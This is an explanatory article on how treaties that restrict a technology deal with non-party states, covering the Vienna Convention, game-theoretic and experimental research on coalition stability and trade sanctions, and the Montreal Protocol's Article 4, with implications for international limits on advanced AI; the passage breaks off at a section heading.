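# How treaties that restrict a technology deal with states that do not join, and what this means for limits on advanced AI

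## Why do states that stay outside a treaty matter?

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. Some treaties restrict a technology or a product. Under one of them, states have stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), coolants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer. Others cover chemical weapons, hazardous waste and tobacco. Each state decides for itself whether to join a treaty, and some decline. There is no world government to force them, and a majority of other states cannot do so either.

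States that stay outside a treaty often do it no harm. Two countries can run an extradition treaty, for example, while the rest of the world ignores it. Treaties that restrict a technology are more fragile, because a state that doesn't join can go on making what the members gave up. It may sell the technology to members, and in the worst case it may cause all the harm the treaty was meant to prevent on its own. Drafters of these treaties therefore have to decide how to deal with outsiders as well as what to ask of members.

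### How a state joins

The rules on joining come from a treaty about treaties, which states concluded in 1969 and whose text the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published as the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). Much of it put into writing what states already did, as the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains, so its rules carry weight even with governments that never joined it. (The United States signed in 1970 and has not ratified, so it stands outside the treaty that defines what standing outside means.)

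States can sign a treaty once negotiators have settled its text. In most large treaties, signing commits a state to fairly little. It shows that the state is willing to continue and gives it the right to ratify. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

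A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, which it does by sending a formal document to whoever keeps the treaty's records, often the UN Secretary-General. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass the laws it needs. If it fails to win approval, the state can remain only a signatory for decades. Some treaties, mainly those on routine business between two states, require only a signature. A state that did not sign a treaty can often accede to it, which has the same legal effect as ratifying but takes one step instead of two.

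A state is not bound by a treaty it has ratified until the treaty enters into force. By default, under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, this happens once every state that negotiated the text has consented to be bound. That would give each negotiator a veto, so drafters tend to write their own condition. They usually require a certain number of ratifications, and sometimes also require that a certain category of states be among them. Strictly speaking, a party is a state that has consented to be bound and for which the treaty is in force. The Vienna Convention's term for any other state is "third State", but the more common term is "non-party", which includes a signatory that never ratified.

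The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control shows how signing a treaty differs from becoming a party to it. The convention was open for signature for a year from June 2003 and gained 168 signatories, according to the WHO FCTC's *Parties*. It entered into force on 27 February 2005, ninety days after the fortieth state had joined. Malawi became the most recent party in 2023. The convention now has 183 parties, at least fifteen of which never signed it.

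A state can also join a treaty without being bound by all of it. When parties amend a treaty, the amendment does not bind a party that declines it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on substances that deplete the ozone layer, builds on this rule by defining non-parties separately for each substance (UN Environment Programme, *Control of trade with non-Parties*). A state that joined the protocol but never accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

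### What a treaty can and cannot do to an outsider

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. The outsider must accept a duty expressly and in writing, but the law presumes that it accepts a right unless it indicates otherwise. The parties cannot use military force to obtain consent, because Article 52 makes a treaty void if it was procured by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter.

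A treaty rule can bind states that have not consented to the treaty if it becomes customary international law, meaning a general practice that states follow because they regard it as law. Article 38 leaves this possibility open. But it offers little help in restricting a new technology, because states have not yet established a practice of following the restriction.

The rule protects outsiders from new obligations, but it does not require the parties to keep treating them as before. If a hundred states agree to stop buying a chemical from anyone who has not joined, the outsider loses customers but takes on no new duty. Other agreements, especially on trade, may limit what the hundred states can do, and whether such penalties are lawful is a separate question. But nearly every non-party measure (any treaty rule that changes how parties deal with states outside the treaty) relies on the parties'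 freedom to change how they treat outsiders. For example, the bans in the Montreal Protocol's trade article all apply to "each party" rather than to the outsider.

### Three kinds of harm

Free-riding is the mildest problem caused by states that stay outside a treaty. A state free-rides when it benefits from other states' restraint without restraining itself. The ozone layer shields every country, so a state that kept making CFCs while others paid to replace them would get the same protection as they did and keep its cheap refrigerants.

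Leakage occurs when a restricted activity moves from a treaty's parties to non-parties. For example, if one country taxes and regulates cigarettes heavily and its neighbour does neither, smugglers can buy them cheaply in the neighbouring country and sell them for more in the first. Some of the smoking that the first country meant to prevent then continues with smuggled cigarettes.

Third, a single outsider could cause the harm that the treaty exists to prevent. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks advanced AI carries this risk. MIRI is a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The team argues that one incautious project in a non-party state could make every party's caution useless. This argument relies on the contested premise that a superintelligence built with present-day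 methods would lead to human extinction. Someone who rejects that premise will see a foreign AI project mostly as a competitor, and will worry more about lost business than about catastrophe.

How much a state outside a treaty matters depends heavily on the type of harm, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten states each emit ten units of a pollutant, and nine of them join a treaty and stop emitting it.

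- With free-riding alone, emissions fall from 100 units to 10. The holdout is getting something for nothing, which may annoy the members enough to make some of them leave, but the treaty has done nine-tenths of its job.
- Now add leakage. Customers in the nine states turn to the tenth, whose factories expand from 10 units to 40. The nine gave up 90 units and the world is only 60 better off, so a third of the effort has leaked away.
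- For the last case, replace the pollutant with a disaster that any one state could set off, and give each state an independent 5% chance of doing so. With all ten active the chance of disaster is about 40%. With nine abstaining it is 5%.

That last result looks better than the phrase "one project is enough" suggests. Partial restraint can greatly reduce the risk even when a single outsider could cause a catastrophe. But the result assumes that the tenth state is as careful as the others and stays that way. The MIRI team argues instead that when only some states join, the most cautious slow down and the reckless race ahead. If the holdout's own chance of causing a catastrophe rises from 5% to 40%, the world is in about as much danger as before, despite the other nine states' restraint.

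Leakage can also make staying out of a treaty more attractive as membership grows. As more states join, whatever the treaty restricts becomes scarcer, so a remaining outsider can earn more by supplying it. Unless the treaty counters this incentive, the last few holdouts may be harder to win over than the first hundred members. Economists have modelled this problem and tested it in laboratory experiments.

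Real cases combine the three problems. When a CFC plant moves to a non-party, the move is leakage, and the host country is also free-riding because it shares the ozone benefit. For AI, the MIRI team lists problems of all three kinds. A few key researchers might move abroad, which would matter a lot because few people can advance the most capable systems. Firms would lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement because rivals outside it would undercut them. Members would also have to pay to monitor non-members, and the cost would be highest at the start, when there are many states to monitor and few to share the expense.

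### Five responses

Treaty designers have answered with five broad devices, often several at once.

- Deny outsiders something they want. The Montreal Protocol's trade article required parties to ban imports of the first group of controlled substances, the main CFCs among them, from non-parties as of 1990, and exports to non-parties as of 1993.
- Pay them to join, in money, technology or access. The MIRI team suggests letting members use a coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries.
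- Hold them to the same standard at the border. The outsider need not join anything, but its goods or ships must meet the treaty's rules to get in. A port inspector who checks every vessel against one standard, whatever flag it flies, is doing this.
- Wait until enough states are in. A minimum participation clause keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough states, or the right ones, have ratified, so that no early joiner carries the burden nearly alone.
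- Rely on example and persuasion, and leave the door open.

Denying trade to an outsider and paying it to join work in different circumstances. Denying trade hurts the outsider only if the treaty's parties control something it cannot easily get elsewhere, and the parties lose the trade too. Payment suits a state that would join if it could afford to, though it can also encourage other states to hold out for a better offer. It is much less effective with a state that wants the forbidden technology for its own sake.

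A standard applied at the border addresses leakage in goods, because exporters in a state outside the treaty gain nothing from laxer rules at home. But it does not cover what that state makes and uses on its own territory, which is where a dangerous laboratory or computer system would be.

Participation clauses set such different conditions for a treaty to take effect that the label alone is not very informative. The tobacco convention needed forty ratifications, roughly a fifth of the world's states, and any forty would do. That threshold ensured a minimum number of members but gave them no assurance that the big producers would join. A clause naming the producers would give that assurance, but it would also let any one of them block the treaty. Even that protection would end once the treaty took effect. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because membership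 later drops below the number needed to start it, unless its own text provides for that.

Persuasion takes the least effort of the methods for dealing with states outside a treaty, but it is also the easiest to dismiss. It is most likely to work when a state gains from the restriction whatever its neighbours do, as when a government wants fewer of its own citizens to smoke. When a state benefits from staying out, the example of others alone gives it little reason to change.

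### Why the question is live for AI in late 2026

Governments have begun to discuss joint control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but the two leading AI powers have so far talked mostly to each other. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. No American or Chinese leader was among them. Within the week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). By 11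 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as launched, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter asking Washington to back international efforts to pace frontier development, though the Center for American Progress notes that the letter did not define the mechanism. None of these texts is a treaty, so no state is yet a party or non-party to a limit on AI, but concern about outsiders already shapes the debate. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A coalition led by those two states, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, would still have to deal with all the others, and a coalition without them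 would start without the leading developers.

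## What do theory and laboratory experiments say about getting states to join?

Economists study this problem with game theory, a method for working out what each player would do given what the others do. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has done much of the work on treaties. There is no world government to enforce a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members keep it because they prefer to. A small example with invented numbers shows why this requirement is hard to meet.

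### Ten equal states

Suppose ten states could each give up a harmful technology. Each state that does so loses 1 unit of welfare but adds 0.3 units to the welfare of every state, including itself. If all ten give it up, each gains 3 units and loses 1, leaving it 2 units better off than if none did.

All ten would therefore like every state to give up the technology. But if the other nine have given it up, a state gets 2.7 by keeping it and 2 by giving it up, because keeping it saves 1 and loses only the 0.3 that its own restraint would have brought it. This advantage of 0.7 is the same however many others give up the technology, so each state does best by keeping it, and they all end up with 0. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

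Now let some of the states form a coalition whose members act together, and who give the technology up only if this leaves them better off than if none of them did. Three states would not bother, since each would receive 0.9 and pay 1. Four would, since each receives 1.2 and pays 1. A coalition of four is also stable:

- If a member leaves, the remaining three stop restraining themselves, and the leaver falls from 0.2 to 0. So nobody leaves.
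- If a fifth state joins, it gets 0.5. Outside it was getting 1.2 for nothing. So nobody joins.

Each of the six outsiders gains six times as much as each member, and the ten states together gain 8 out of a possible 20. The size of the stable coalition is the cost divided by the benefit (1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3), rounded up to four. It doesn't depend on the total number of states, so with 190 states the stable coalition would still have four members and would achieve almost nothing.

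Two more general models in Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) also indicated that when many countries share a resource, treaties can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a version in which ten states choose how much pollution to cut rather than whether to cut it. In that version, the treaty is stable with three members. Each member earns 4,600 and each outsider 6,200, and a fourth state would drop to 5,600 by joining. The treaty raises the world's total from 38,000 to 57,200, which is about 12% of the possible gain, as full cooperation would bring the total to 200,000.

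Large coalitions are sometimes stable. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that the number of states able to sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. Sometimes three states are too many, while in other cases 200 can sustain it. In the ten-state example, if the benefit of each state's restraint falls from 0.3 to 0.11, the coalition needs all ten members before they gain from restraint. Every member is then indispensable, so none leaves. But each state now gains only 0.1 from full restraint instead of 2. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett calls it depressing that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would bring the most.

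States deal with each other for decades, so they could punish a defector later. Theorists have shown that patient players who keep meeting can sustain almost any outcome this way. In the example, nine states could threaten to take the technology up again for good if the tenth ever did. But carrying out that threat would cut each of the nine states' payoffs from 1.7 to 0, so they would be tempted to renegotiate and leave the defector unpunished. Barrett argues that real treaty members can always renegotiate like this, and that once they can, three or more states may be unable to sustain full cooperation.

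### What a trade ban changes

Because the threat to resume the harmful activity is so weak, treaty designers have looked for a penalty unrelated to that activity. Suppose the treaty bans trade between members and non-members, and each lost trading partner leaves a state 0.2 worse off. The ban hurts both sides, since a lone member or a lone outsider loses nine partners.

The table shows what a state gets by joining and by staying out, depending on how many of the other nine have joined.

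| Others who have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

If six others have joined, a state still does slightly better by staying out, but if seven have, it does better by joining. So there are now two stable outcomes. One is that every state has joined and none wants to leave. The other is that no state has joined and none wants to go first, because the first member would give up the technology and all its trade at once. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what enough of the others do.

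The small coalition of four has disappeared, and its members would now each lose 1. A trade ban that few states apply is worse for those states than no treaty.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives a general formula for the tipping point, the number of other members above which a state gains by joining. In the example's terms, the tipping point is half the number of other states, plus the net cost of restraint divided by twice the trade loss per partner. This gives 4.5 + 0.7/0.4, or 6.25.

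Under the formula, the tipping point is always more than half of the other states, so a government that thinks each of the others has an even chance of joining will see staying out as the safer choice. If trade is worth too little, the tipping point exceeds the total number of states, and the ban achieves nothing however many states apply it. In the example, this happens when the loss from each lost trading partner is less than about 0.08.

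### Choosing the better outcome

A minimum participation clause can get the ten states from the bad outcome to the good one. Suppose the treaty, including its trade ban, takes effect only once eight states have ratified. Then look at the choice facing any one state:

- If fewer than seven others ratify, the treaty never starts, and ratifying has cost nothing.
- If exactly seven others ratify, this state's ratification brings the treaty into force and earns it 1. Refusing leaves it with 0.
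- If eight or nine others ratify, the treaty starts anyway, and the table's logic applies: joining beats staying out.

Ratifying is never worse for a state than not ratifying, and it is sometimes better, so every state should ratify. States that were afraid to commit before others did no longer have to.

A lower threshold of seven members would be enough to draw in the remaining three states. But a treaty normally stays in force when members leave, and one of the seven could gain a little by leaving (0.6 against 0.5). With eight members, no member would gain by leaving. A threshold of four would be a mistake because the ban would take effect but leave its members worse off.

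Barrett analysed this combination of trade sanctions and a participation threshold in a 1997 article, *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*. In his model, a ban on trade between parties and non-parties creates the tipping point, and negotiators set the threshold based on it. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the Montreal Protocol's trade article and entry conditions this way.

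Without the ban, the clause does much less to get states to join. If eight states must ratify and there is no penalty for staying out, the eighth still gains by joining, because otherwise the treaty fails. A ninth state would lose by joining, since it gets 2.4 outside and 1.7 inside. Each state would therefore prefer to be one of the two that are not needed. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice examined why states accept such clauses when they know they will be tempted to free-ride. They modelled the choice of threshold as part of the negotiation and found that states do choose a binding one, but that it supports only a partial coalition.

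A threshold of ten would make every state's ratification necessary, but the threat to abandon the treaty if one state refuses is not credible. If nine states have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine can get 1.7 each by changing the rule and going ahead, and 0 each by sticking to it. The tenth state can foresee that they will prefer to change the rule.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that limited industrialised countries' emissions, needed a minimum level of ratification to take effect but did not impose trade penalties on states that stayed out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, judged that this threshold had done little to change states' behaviour. After the United States said it would not ratify, Canada and Japan made their ratification conditional on generous credit for carbon "sinks" such as forests. This credit increased participation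 but reduced what the treaty achieved.

### Climate clubs

The Yale economist William Nordhaus tried to find out how large a trade penalty would have to be in practice. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from countries outside the group. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive and does not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods.

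He divided the world into 15 regions, each with its own output, emissions, trade and cost of cutting pollution. He then simulated 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with eleven tariffs from 0 to 10%. For each version, he used a computer to search for a stable membership, meaning one where no group of regions could do better for itself by joining or leaving. The search found one in 38 of the 44 versions.

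With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also started the simulation from Kyoto's original membership, without penalties, and it collapsed every time. With a tariff, the results depended heavily on how much the club asked of its members:

- At $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% or more brought in every region. With full membership these prices would cut emissions by 9% and 18%.
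- At $50, which would cut them by 36%, a 5% tariff achieved over nine-tenths of the possible economic gain. Two regions still stayed out at 6%.
- At $100, which would cut them by 72%, even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in. At middling tariffs so few regions joined that the average carbon price worldwide was lower than under the $50 club.

The last result matters for any strict treaty because the cost of complying rises steeply as the restriction tightens, while the cost of being shut out of trade stays the same. A tariff that easily enforces a mild limit may therefore do nothing to enforce a severe one.

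Nordhaus's worked example for the United States shows where the incentive to join comes from. If the other rich countries are in a $25 club with no tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Of that $52.3 billion swing, only $15.6 billion is the penalty it avoids. The other $36.7 billion is what it gains by imposing tariffs on the countries still outside, and this gain depends on Nordhaus's assumption that those countries do not retaliate.

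### The laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg object to the assumption that outsiders will not retaliate. Charging a tariff is in a country's interest unless it expects one in return, so an outsider's promise not to retaliate is hard to believe. In their theory, joining can be a country's best choice whatever the others do, but only if outsiders cannot retaliate. If they can, the best possible case is a coordination game like the one above. Barrett and Dannenberg could not predict from theory which of the game's two outcomes people would reach, so they ran an experiment.

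In the experiment, 600 students at two German universities played in groups of five. Each student played 25 rounds with the same four anonymous partners and earned 4 cents in real money per token. In every round, each player handed in a red or a black card. A red card gave every player 2 tokens, and a black card gave only its owner 5. Red represented restraint and black represented free-riding, though the instructions never mentioned trade or public goods.

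In the unlinked game, players also received a fixed payment that stood for free trade. In the linked game, red and black players lost the trade payment with each other, as they would under a tariff with retaliation. Every group played the unlinked game for five rounds, then voted four times, each time choosing which game to play for the next five rounds.

The experimenters varied the value of trade and the rule for linking. When trade was valuable, a player did better with red if at least three of the other four chose red; when it was less valuable, all four had to. Under the unilateral rule, one vote put everybody into the linked game, and players could then play any card. Under the multilateral rule, linkage needed three votes out of five when trade was valuable and four when it was less valuable, and those who voted for it had to play red. That rule is a minimum participation clause with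 binding commitments. Twenty groups played each combination.

| Value of trade and decision rule | Groups linking after first vote | Red cards in those groups | Groups linking after last vote | Red cards in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, unilateral | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| High, multilateral | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Low, unilateral | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Low, multilateral | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

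In the opening rounds, without linkage, players handed in red 40 to 46% of the time. Linkage usually raised that share, but did so far more reliably when the group had agreed to it. With low trade values and the unilateral rule, all twenty groups tried linkage, but fewer than half coordinated. In 15 of the 18 failures across the unilateral groups, the players either kept failing or abandoned linkage.

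The drawback of the multilateral rule was that it delayed linkage. A player could not lose by voting for linkage under that rule, yet most groups with low trade values rejected it at the first vote. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that players were pessimistic about how others would behave. A player who expects the others to choose cards at random will think the unlinked game more profitable, and players who never took part in the linked game did tend to expect the same behaviour in both. Support for linkage grew as players gained experience. When trade was worth little, average earnings were higher under the multilateral rule than under the unilateral one. When trade was worth a lot, average earnings were about the same under both rules, but the worst-off quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule.

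Two further versions of the experiment tested whether voting or commitment made the difference. In both, linkage needed a majority, but its supporters remained free to play black. These groups did no better than the unilateral ones. *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), the published version of the study, concludes that success requires both a majority agreement and a commitment by that majority. On this evidence, a declaration that many states support a limit would not be enough, even if it said that outsiders would be penalized.

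The experiment is a fair test of the logic but a weak guide to how large the effects would be among 190 governments, because it used groups of five students with identical payoffs. The design also guaranteed free trade whenever a group declined to link, so it could not show whether linkage might start a wider trade war.

### Would members carry out the threat?

In the ten-state example, with nine states in the treaty and one outside, enforcing the trade ban lowers each member's payoff by 0.2. If the holdout will not join even under the ban, each member would rather keep trading with it, and a holdout that knows this can ignore the threat. Barrett argues that punishments in general usually hurt those who impose them, and that harsher punishments hurt them more.

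He thinks the Montreal Protocol's trade ban was credible mainly because of leakage. Suppose open trade lets the holdout expand its production of the banned technology, and this costs each member 0.3. Cutting off trade then saves each member 0.1 on balance, so the members will do it. Leakage makes a partial treaty less effective, but it also gives the members a selfish reason to enforce the trade ban. They don't have that reason when an outsider's exports do them no harm.

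Barrett is more doubtful about climate change. Making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so sanctions would have to cover a huge range of goods, and he warned in 2008 that trade restrictions strong enough to matter might lack both credibility and legitimacy. Nordhaus addresses the credibility problem by choosing a small tariff, which can benefit the country that charges it. He would also amend international trade law to permit the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, but the states he wants to penalise would first have to accept that amendment.

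If the threat of a trade ban persuades all ten states to join, no state imposes the ban and no trade is lost. So when a sanction has never been imposed, it is easy to misjudge, because it may have been either useless or completely effective.

Paying states to join has a credibility problem too. Barrett argues that when a treaty must be self-enforcing, payments alone hardly change what it can achieve, because the states that are supposed to pay can free-ride on each other's contributions. Nordhaus adds that bargaining over money can break up a coalition. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can decide, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80, and another majority can then overturn that division in the same way. He therefore excludes payments from his model, though he would exempt the poorest countries from membership duties.

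### States of different sizes

Assuming that states are equal simplifies the arithmetic but obscures which states have to join. In this version, two of the ten states are large markets, and the costs and benefits of restraint are unchanged. Losing trade with a large state costs a small state 0.55, and losing trade with another small state costs it 0.1. Losing trade with all nine other states still costs it 1.8.

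If both large states have joined, a small state gains by joining once at least two other small states have. If neither large state has joined, a small state does better staying out, even when the other seven small states are members. A treaty that required any eight ratifications could therefore take effect with only the eight small states, each of which would then want to leave. Requiring both large states to ratify avoids this but gives each of them a veto.

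Differences between states also make it harder to predict who joins, because several different coalitions may be stable. According to the FAO text, these differences help in one respect, since the states that gain most have a reason to go first, whereas identical states would each wait for the others. In Nordhaus's simulations with a tariff, Canada joined 88% of the time and the European Union 83%, against 63% for China, 53% for India and 45% for South Africa. Regions with carbon-heavy economies tended to stay out because complying cost them more. South Africa's preferred carbon price was $9 a ton and the European Union's was $38.

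Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled a world with two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much climate damage they suffer. They found that, depending on how much the groups differ, threatening free-riders with an embargo can stabilise a global agreement that would otherwise collapse, or it can be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. A penalty that worked for one treaty may therefore not work for another, depending on who the outsiders are and what they want.

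### When one outsider can cause the whole harm

All these models suit pollution, where harm adds up and each state's restraint removes a share of it. There is much less research on disasters that a single state could cause. Nordhaus discusses the subject in one paragraph, without modelling it. He suggests that if emissions above some threshold caused unlimited damage, many different combinations of national cuts could keep the world below it, and an agreement might survive one state leaving but not several joining and leaving.

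To adapt the ten-state example to the extreme case, suppose each state still loses 1 by giving up the technology, but gains 3 if all ten give it up and nothing otherwise. Full restraint is worth 2 to each state, as at the start, but no state has a reason to free-ride, because defecting from the other nine would lose it 3 to save 1. Full membership is therefore stable without a trade ban. So is having no members, because a state that joined alone would lose 1 and gain nothing. States that agree about the danger need assurance that the others will join more than they need penalties.

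The problem arises when one government doubts the danger. If it values avoiding the danger at 0.5 instead of 3, it will stay out, and the other nine will gain nothing from their restraint. It would lose 1.8 from a trade ban by all nine, which is enough to make it join if it loses only 1 by giving up the technology. If it expected the technology to be worth more than 2.3, it would accept the ban and carry on. A participation clause would not help much either, because the threshold would have to be ten, which would give the doubting state a veto.

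Independent risks fall between this case and pollution. Suppose again that each active state has a 5% chance of setting off a disaster. When the other nine are all active, one state's restraint lowers the total risk by about 3 percentage points, from 40% to 37%. When none of the others is active, it lowers the risk by 5 points, from 5% to zero, so restraint becomes more valuable to each state as others join. A government that judged it would lose 25 times as much from the disaster as from restraint would want to join once five of the other nine had, even without a ban or a payment.

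A government that put the loss at 15 times the cost would never want to join, whatever the others did. For advanced AI, the size of that loss is disputed. Some states outside an AI agreement might be free-riders that privately welcome the others' restraint. Others might not believe there was much to restrain, and assurances that everyone else had joined would not persuade them to join.

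## How does the Montreal Protocol treat states that have not joined?

The Montreal Protocol combines a trade ban, an entry threshold and payments, and gives developing countries extra time. All of these depend on each party's obligation to keep its production and consumption of the listed chemicals under ceilings that fall in steps, in most cases to zero. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, which measures how much of a chemical a country adds to its own market. Industrialised parties had to cut their CFC consumption to a quarter of its 1986 level in 1994 and to zero in 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential.

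### What Article 4 bans

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol bans trade in certain bulk chemicals with states that have not joined. The import ban dates from 1990 and the export ban from 1993, and they first covered CFCs and the halons used in fire extinguishers. The current wording is in *Article 4*, from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

The export ban was narrower in the original 1987 text, published by the Ozone Secretariat, which barred only developing-country parties from exporting to non-parties. Industrialised parties could still export to them, but from 1993 could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. If a country made 100 tonnes of CFCs and sold 20 to a non-party, its consumption would count as 100 tonnes instead of 80, so under a tight ceiling each tonne sold to the non-party left one tonne less for customers at home. Developing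 countries had looser ceilings, so this rule would have restrained them less, which may be why they were given an outright ban. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 extended the export ban to every party.

A ban on bulk chemicals still lets an outsider put its own CFCs into refrigerators and export those. The parties dealt with this in June 1991 by adopting a list of products that contain CFCs or halons:

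- air conditioning units for cars and trucks
- refrigerators, freezers and other household and commercial cooling equipment
- aerosols, except medical ones
- portable fire extinguishers
- insulation boards, panels and pipe covers
- pre-polymers, which are ingredients for making foam

Parties that did not object to the list had one year after it took effect to ban imports of these goods from non-parties, though a family moving house could still bring its refrigerator. Article 4 does not stop a party from selling a finished refrigerator to a non-party.

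Some goods are made with CFCs but contain none, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Article 4 gave the parties until 1994 to determine whether they could ban or restrict imports of such goods from non-parties. In 1993, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, they concluded that this was "not feasible" at that stage and asked their expert panel to review the matter regularly. The decision gives no reason, but a ban would clearly have been hard to enforce, because a clean circuit board looks the same whatever solvent was used, so a customs officer would need to know what went on inside a foreign factory. The Ozone Secretariat's index of decisions on trade with non-parties lists no later ban on such goods. A non-party could therefore use CFCs in its factories and still sell the output to parties, provided that no CFCs were left in it.

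The rules on production technology are looser than those on chemicals. Parties must "discourage" its export to non-parties as far as practicable, but need not ban it. They must also not give new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. So a company might still sell a CFC plant to a non-party, but without its government's financial backing. Neither rule covers technology for recycling or destroying the chemicals or for developing substitutes, so a non-party that wants to give up CFCs can still buy it.

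To make the bans enforceable, the Protocol requires parties to report their trade with non-parties separately from trade with each other. An article added later also requires them to license imports and exports.

### Outsiders that comply anyway

Paragraph 8 of Article 4 exempts some non-parties from the trade bans. If a state submits its data and a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the Protocol's controls, including those on trade with other non-parties, members may trade with it as if it had joined. The exemption covered only imports in the 1987 version but now covers exports too.

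The parties have used this exemption repeatedly. The Ozone Secretariat's index of these decisions begins with Colombia in 1992. In 2005 the parties applied the exemption to Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan, which had not yet accepted a 1999 amendment. Three of the four were members of the European Union and seem to have been late in accepting the amendment rather than opposed to the treaty.

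Under the exemption, a state is penalized for its conduct rather than for refusing to sign. A state also gains little by staying out, because an exempt outsider must follow the controls but cannot vote on new ones, and the parties decide whether it is exempt. An exempt state may attend meetings as an observer, and the Protocol requires the Secretariat to encourage this.

Under Article 17, a state that joins late must immediately meet the obligations that apply to the founding members at that time, unless it qualifies for the developing-country schedule.

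### Inside for one chemical, outside for another

The parties can use an adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals the Protocol already lists. An adjustment needs only a two-thirds majority if the parties can't reach consensus, and it binds every party, even those that voted against it. To add new chemicals, the parties have used amendments, which bind only the states that ratify them. Paragraph 9 therefore defines non-parties chemical by chemical.

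The table shows how the Protocol would treat an industrialised state that had ratified the 1987 text but none of the later amendments, if that state did not seek an exemption.

| Chemicals | Agreement that controls them | The state's position | Trade with states that accepted that agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs and halons | 1987 Protocol | Party | Allowed, within the ceilings |
| Carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | London Amendment, 1990 | Non-party | Banned from August 1993 |
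| HCFCs, milder substitutes for CFCs | Copenhagen Amendment, 1992, and Beijing Amendment, 1999 | Non-party | Banned from 2004 |
| HFCs, which replaced both CFCs and HCFCs | Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Non-party | Ban due in 2033 |

A state that had joined the Montreal Protocol but not its London Amendment was an ordinary member for CFCs. When the other parties brought forward the end of CFC production, their decision applied to it as well. For carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, it counted as a non-party, just like a country that had never joined the Protocol. The London Amendment took effect on 10 August 1992, and its trade bans followed within a year. At first not every member applied the bans, because they bound only states that had accepted the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) counted 65 such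 states at the end of July 1993. A state outside the amendment could still trade in carbon tetrachloride with other parties that had not ratified it, but each new ratification left fewer of them.

HCFCs were harder to handle because two amendments controlled them. The Copenhagen Amendment limited their consumption, and the Beijing Amendment limited their production and added the trade ban. According to a document for the parties' 2003 meeting, on the Ozone Secretariat's website, the controls on a single substance had never before been split between two amendments. It was unclear whether a state that had accepted only the Copenhagen Amendment counted as an outsider. In 2003 the parties decided that an industrialised state had to accept both amendments to count as a party for HCFCs, and that developing states would not count as outsiders until their own HCFC limits began in 2016. The parties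 later moved the start of those limits to 2013 and, according to the Ozone Secretariat, then cancelled the old trade date as well. In 2012, shortly before the new date, they applied the paragraph 8 exemption to seven developing countries still outside the Beijing Amendment, including Kenya, Ecuador and Bolivia (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision XXIV/2*).

New controls on a substance do not automatically ban trade in it with states that have not joined. The parties agreed to control HCFCs in 1992 and commissioned a study of trade measures in 1993, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/20*, but the ban began only in 2004.

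### The threshold for starting

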